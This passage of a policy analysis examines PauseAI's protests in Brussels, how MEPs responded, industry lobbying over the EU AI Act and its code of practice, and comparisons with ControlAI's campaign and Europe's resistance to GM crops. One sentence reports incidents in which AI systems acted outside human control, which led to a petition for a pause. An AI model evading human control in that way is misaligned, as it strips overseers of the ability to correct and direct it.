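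The second version, conditional restrictions on development, is much closer to a pause, because a company might have to stop training until it met certain conditions. Rules on internal deployment would still let it train a more powerful model but would require it to manage how its own staff used it. Benifei may have said both. Without a transcript or an independent report, the safer reading is that he was willing to extend the existing rules to cover what happens inside companies, and perhaps to discuss limits on development.

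Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, spoke in the most general terms of the four. He said that AI needs a global approach and that the EU "can still influence governance structures". His remarks support the idea of European leadership but include no goal for it.

PauseAI chose these quotations and had every reason to include an MEP's endorsement of a pause if it had one. It included none, which suggests that none of the eight gave one in public. Its headline is accurate in this respect, since it describes the parliamentarians as people who "acknowledge" the risks, not as supporters of a pause.

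The discussion also covered risks other than extinction. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's funder, predicted that managerial skills would no longer be needed in four years, and Russell warned of autonomous weapons that could kill a million people at the press of a button. These risks gave MEPs more reasons to take an interest, though they could support protecting jobs or banning such weapons without wanting to stop the training of new models.

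### The demonstration on Place du Luxembourg

That afternoon the protesters met on Place du Luxembourg, the square in front of the Parliament. PauseAI (2026) had announced the demonstration for 15:30 to 16:30 and got permission from the police. It planned speeches, placards that volunteers had made over the weekend, and a large black box to represent systems whose workings nobody understands. Passers-by would be able to sign PauseAI's statement.

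PauseAI had three demands of the EU:

1. It should open negotiations on a global treaty to pause the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) beyond the current state of the art. The pause would depend on demonstrable progress in safety research.
2. It should establish international oversight before anyone builds larger systems. This would include monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety evaluations and red lines that somebody can enforce.
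3. It should champion democratic governance, so that a few companies and governments do not decide alone about a technology that affects everyone.

The first demand is clearer than the one PauseAI made at Microsoft's office in 2023, which was for a summit. By 2026 governments had held several AI summits and none had led to a pause, so asking for treaty negotiations was a reasonable next step. The second overlaps with the AI Act, which already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but PauseAI wanted such checks worldwide and as a condition for further development. The third includes little that an institution could carry out. PauseAI did not mention the Commission's November proposal to amend the AI Act in any of the three, even though MEPs were among those who could change it.

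PauseAI counted around 100 people at the demonstration. It was the closing event of PauseCon, a conference with about 80 participants, so most of the crowd had probably come to Brussels for the conference. There may have been only a few dozen local residents and other supporters.

PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. The two Brussels figures show similar growth, from five people to 100 in 33 months, or a doubling about every seven and a half months. But two data points cannot establish a trend, and PauseAI had brought together volunteers from fifteen countries for the second protest. Five days later, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes,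 helped with the march.

No independent report of the Brussels demonstration is known. Da Rui and Fournes write that the conference in Parliament brought press coverage but name no outlet, whereas for London they name the BBC and MIT Technology Review. There is therefore less outside evidence for this demonstration than for the smaller one in 2023, when Volpicelli wrote a whole article for Politico about five protesters.

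### After February 2026

According to PauseAI's leaders, participants founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks of the conference, and several others met their own MEPs to follow up. With a Belgian group, future protests in Brussels no longer need volunteers to travel from abroad, but the group does not give PauseAI a permanent lobbying presence there. Da Rui and Fournes set out three budgets for the international organisation, and only the largest, at about $3.5 million a year, would pay for senior public affairs staff in places such as the EU. They also warned that their money would run out in October 2026.

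PauseAI has not reported another street protest in Brussels since. It planned its next PauseCon for London on 5–7 September, according to its *PauseCon London 26 applications now open* (2026). In August another organisation, WeMove Europe, took a similar demand to the EU, prompted by incidents in which AI systems had acted outside human control. Its petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), asks the Commission, Parliament and member states to lead efforts towards a temporary pause that would last until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. The petition also calls for stronger data protection and for AI that serves the common good rather than investors, neither of which PauseAI demands.

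## What the protests could influence

For a demonstration to change EU law, journalists have to report it or officials have to notice it. Someone with a role in law-making then has to meet the organisers and take up their cause, and finally a negotiator has to add wording to the legal text. There is some evidence that PauseAI's protests in Brussels achieved the early steps, but none that they led to new wording.

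### From the street to the legal text

Politico, which people in EU politics read, covered the 2023 protest, but no independent outlet is known to have covered the much larger 2026 protest.

PauseAI's access to EU policymakers improved. Its 2023 meeting with a Commission official was postponed, and there is no sign that it took place, whereas eight MEPs came to its conference in February 2026. The demonstration began after the conference had ended, so it cannot have brought them there. They more likely came because an MEP co-hosted the conference and a famous computer scientist spoke at it.

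None of the MEPs PauseAI quoted called for a pause. Brando Benifei's remarks are the easiest to compare over time. When Fortune asked him in July 2023 whether he shared Sam Altman's fear of extinction, he replied that such risks "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either" (Vanham, 2023). By 2026 he was calling loss of control a real threat. That change in emphasis could also reflect his work on the code of practice during much of 2025, or the major advances in AI. PauseAI's leaders credit their conference only with his suggestion that the code might be extended.

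No provision of the AI Act or the code can be traced to PauseAI. While its volunteers were preparing their placards, MEPs were working on the Commission's plan to amend the Act. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, their changes set fixed dates for the high-risk rules and a shorter delay for the rules on watermarking AI-made content. To influence the law that winter, a group needed a position on such details.

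### The demands beside the law

| PauseAI's demand | AI Act | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of more powerful systems | No halt; training continues under supervision | No halt |
| Negotiate a global treaty | Nothing; the Act covers the EU market | Nothing |
| Make safety evaluations compulsory | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Explains how to evaluate; drafts included outside evaluators in some cases |
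| Oversee computing power | Training compute helps decide which models face stricter duties, and providers must report passing the threshold | Applies its safety chapter to those models |
| Set enforceable red lines | Bans some uses of AI, but sets no ceiling on a model's abilities | Providers must assess dangers including loss of control |

PauseAI's demands and the EU's rules overlap most on evaluations. A commentary in Fortune (2025), written before the code was final, described tests by independent bodies for cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, and put the number of companies building the most capable models at about ten. PauseAI wants to require companies to pass such tests before further training, which the Act does not do. The Act also has no system for tracking chips or inspecting data centres to find secret training runs.

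Fournes' view that the Act was not designed for existential risk has support from Benifei, one of the law's lead negotiators, who told Vanham in 2023 that "reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". The view fits the code less well, because the code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must examine.

In 2023, PauseAI could also have opposed two changes that Microsoft wanted, without giving up its call for a pause. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Microsoft asked governments during the trilogues to exempt foundation models that were not on the market and to remove references to independent experts. A model that a company is still developing and no outsider is checking is close to what PauseAI fears most.

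### Industry's share of the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. In *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, it counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held so far that year. Of these, 84 (86%) were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google. Another twelve were with civil society groups and one was with academics.

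The following March, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of meetings in 2023 at 78%. It did not publish the number of meetings, but this lower figure probably covers the whole year. If so, and if the categories stayed the same, officials must have held at least ten more meetings with people outside industry before the year ended. That is plausible for the weeks when the dispute over foundation models was in the news.

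MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI by 12 October 2023, and 185 of them (66%) were with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Most took place before Parliament's vote in June. The busiest month was March, when MEPs were proposing duties for general-purpose AI.

These counts include only meetings that officials and MEPs declared, and they measure access, not influence. They leave out meetings in national capitals, where Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the decisive lobbying took place. The German developer Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of the French company Dust wrote that the state had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before.

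Companies also proposed specific amendments, while PauseAI's leaflet had offered none. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with a column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth headed "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for each change. An official who agreed with Meta could copy its wording into a negotiating paper.

The gap in resources has since widened. The technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. PauseAI's leaders say their international organisation has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023.

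### Who had a say in the code

Over 1,000 parties asked to take part in drafting the code of practice, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that companies that build the models got their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. They could not unmute themselves in meetings and reacted with emojis. They got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

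The companies used their access to weaken some of the protections. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the list of risks that providers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. Loss of human oversight, PauseAI's main worry, had been on the compulsory list in the second draft. PauseAI's protests of that period did not mention the code, so the concern had reached the drafters by some other route, perhaps through the researchers among them.

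In March 2025, Benifei and other politicians who had negotiated the Act also intervened, asking the responsible commissioner to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks (Benifei, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code, told Fortune that the letter had suggestions for improving the code's language. Benifei later welcomed the final version, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The letter's signatories knew the text, and the Commission had reason to listen to them. PauseAI's best chance of influencing such a document is probably to persuade someone in their position.

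### The campaigns of late 2023

Two organisations that share PauseAI's fear of extinction, the campaign group ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, did campaign on the text of the AI Act. When France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, both tried to stop what they called an exemption.

In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute argued that firms downstream cannot repair a faulty model, and that a code of conduct would be too weak because companies can ignore one, as X did when it left the EU's code on disinformation. It also dismissed the data sheets that the three governments proposed, since developers would be assessing themselves. Because these arguments did not depend on believing in superintelligence, the Institute could point to allies such as the European Digital SME Alliance, whose 45,000 member firms did not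 want to carry the compliance burden for large developers. The Institute's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* lists other parts of the campaign, including a table comparing the proposals and an article on the harm to start-ups.

YouGov polled about 4,400 adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain for ControlAI between 21 and 28 November. More than two thirds in each country agreed that developers of foundation models should have to prove their models safe, according to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). Between 63% and 68% wanted companies to register large training runs with governments. Euronews covered the poll during the talks, in Davies's *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023).

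ControlAI now lists among its achievements that it "defeated" the exemption (ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*). The final Act did not exempt foundation models from binding duties, but the three governments did get lighter ones. Corporate Europe Observatory regarded the deal as a major victory for the developers, pointing out that most models face only transparency rules and that the negotiators had dropped Parliament's checks on fundamental rights. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the result "perfectly manageable".

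The second part, that ControlAI brought this about, is much harder to check. Parliament's negotiators and several governments had wanted binding rules before the campaign began, and many others were pressing for the same thing. Davies also reported an open letter to the French, German and Italian leaders from Atomium, a science and democracy organisation, and the creative industries wanted to know what material the models had been trained on, according to Fortune (2023). ControlAI names no government or negotiator that changed position because of its work. Internal papers might settle the question, and such papers can sometimes be obtained, as Corporate Europe Observatory did with Google's and Microsoft's lobbying documents through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. Until someone finds similar evidence about ControlAI, its campaign is best seen as one of many efforts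 on the side that partly won.

Even so, it had a plausible way of affecting the outcome, because it addressed a decision that governments were about to make and asked for something they could grant. PauseAI's protests in Brussels did neither.

### Why PauseAI protests anyway

PauseAI's leaders have a different aim, which is to organise people who care about AI. In their appeal for funding, they imagine an MEP who gets an excellent briefing from a ControlAI expert, more or less believes it and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about AI. PauseAI argues that a better briefing would not make her act, and that she needs to know that people who care about the issue will remember it at the next election.

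On this theory, a protest mainly signals how many people care and how much. The theory also explains why PauseAI sticks to one demand. Its leaders say that they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if someone found one, but that a movement cannot rally around a carefully hedged list of policies. They hope to have an organisation ready when some shocking event makes politicians willing to act.

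This argument has some merit. ControlAI's poll found large majorities in favour of strict AI rules, but people who tell a pollster they agree may never raise the subject with a politician. One PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's assistant saying that no constituent had ever raised AI. The leaders' main example from Brussels, Bricmont's reported request for more public support, is weaker evidence because such a request can also be a polite way to decline.

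The demonstration of February 2026 was poorly suited to sending this signal. MEPs answer to voters at home, and the crowd came largely from an international conference, so few of the politicians inside could have seen many of their own voters in it. PauseAI's email tool fits the theory better, since it lets people write to their own representatives in under a minute. Its first campaign produced thousands of emails across fourteen countries, though such a quick message is weak evidence of the sender's commitment.

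### The precedent of modified crops

The most detailed historical argument for AI protests comes from a summer research project that studied Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops to draw lessons for AI. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and another ten on studies of social movements, and surveyed six expert historians.

Opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy about tampering with food and animals, and campaigners took advantage of this unease, although neither event involved modified crops. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and by 1999 the EU had in effect stopped approving new crops. The researcher found no protests of tens of thousands of people in those years. Small,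 theatrical protests got plenty of coverage, as did a small protest at University College London in May 2023, when Sam Altman was speaking there.

The case study is good evidence that a small movement can help stop a profitable technology in Europe. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researcher studied only one case and chose it knowing that the protesters had won. The researcher had also taken part in AI protests, as disclosed in the project, and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. The researcher asked whether protests could bring about a US-led pause, not whether they could change EU law.

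PauseAI's protests in Brussels lack several of the conditions that helped campaigners against genetically modified crops. Green parties in national governments supported those campaigners, and each government could impose its own ban, which put pressure on the rest of the EU. The AI Act largely prevents member states from adding stricter rules for the most capable models. Shoppers lost almost nothing by avoiding modified food, while many people use AI every day. Most importantly, a European country could keep a modified crop out of its own fields even if American farmers planted it, but it gains much less from banning a training run that then takes place in Texas.

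Another problem, raised by a reader of the project, is that most plant scientists think Europe restricted the crops too tightly. The researcher agreed. Protests can change policy whether or not the protesters are right about the danger.

### Objections and replies

The researcher considered the lack of political allies the biggest obstacle to a pause. PauseAI's leaders would answer that allies appear once voters make it safe for them to speak out. The conference in Parliament is modest evidence of progress, but it drew only eight of the 720 MEPs.

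PauseAI's leaders respond to the objection that their numbers are small by saying that they have had very little money and that about two hundred people now apply to volunteer every month. The lack of money may well explain why the protests have been small, but it is not evidence that more money would turn applicants into a constituency that MEPs notice. Until 2026, PauseAI also could not count how many people took part in its campaigns.

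Some critics doubt that the organisers are skilled enough to control what they are building. One of them, who supports a global halt, passed on the worry that more experienced political actors would take control of the public anger that PauseAI stirs up. AI companies, for instance, might set up a self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research may continue, and then block their competitors while continuing their own work. PauseAI's leaders accept that the danger is real, but say they guard against it by making a single clear demand, binding every national group to a charter, and keeping the right to withdraw the PauseAI name from any group that departs from the charter.

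Those measures can give PauseAI control over its own groups, but not over what officials do once the public is worried. The companies had workshops to themselves during the drafting of the code, which suggests that the critics' scenario is plausible. To guard against it, PauseAI would need people who follow the texts closely. Its leaders plan to hire a policy director if they can raise about $1 million a year.

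Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the message itself. In 2023 it wrote that talk of existential risk helped big technology companies by getting them meetings with political leaders and drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. PauseAI's leaders respond by citing the London march they held with Pull the Plug, where they say people who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause as well. This is PauseAI's own account, and the crowd was friendly, but such an alliance would at least make it harder for companies to use one set of worries to dismiss the other.
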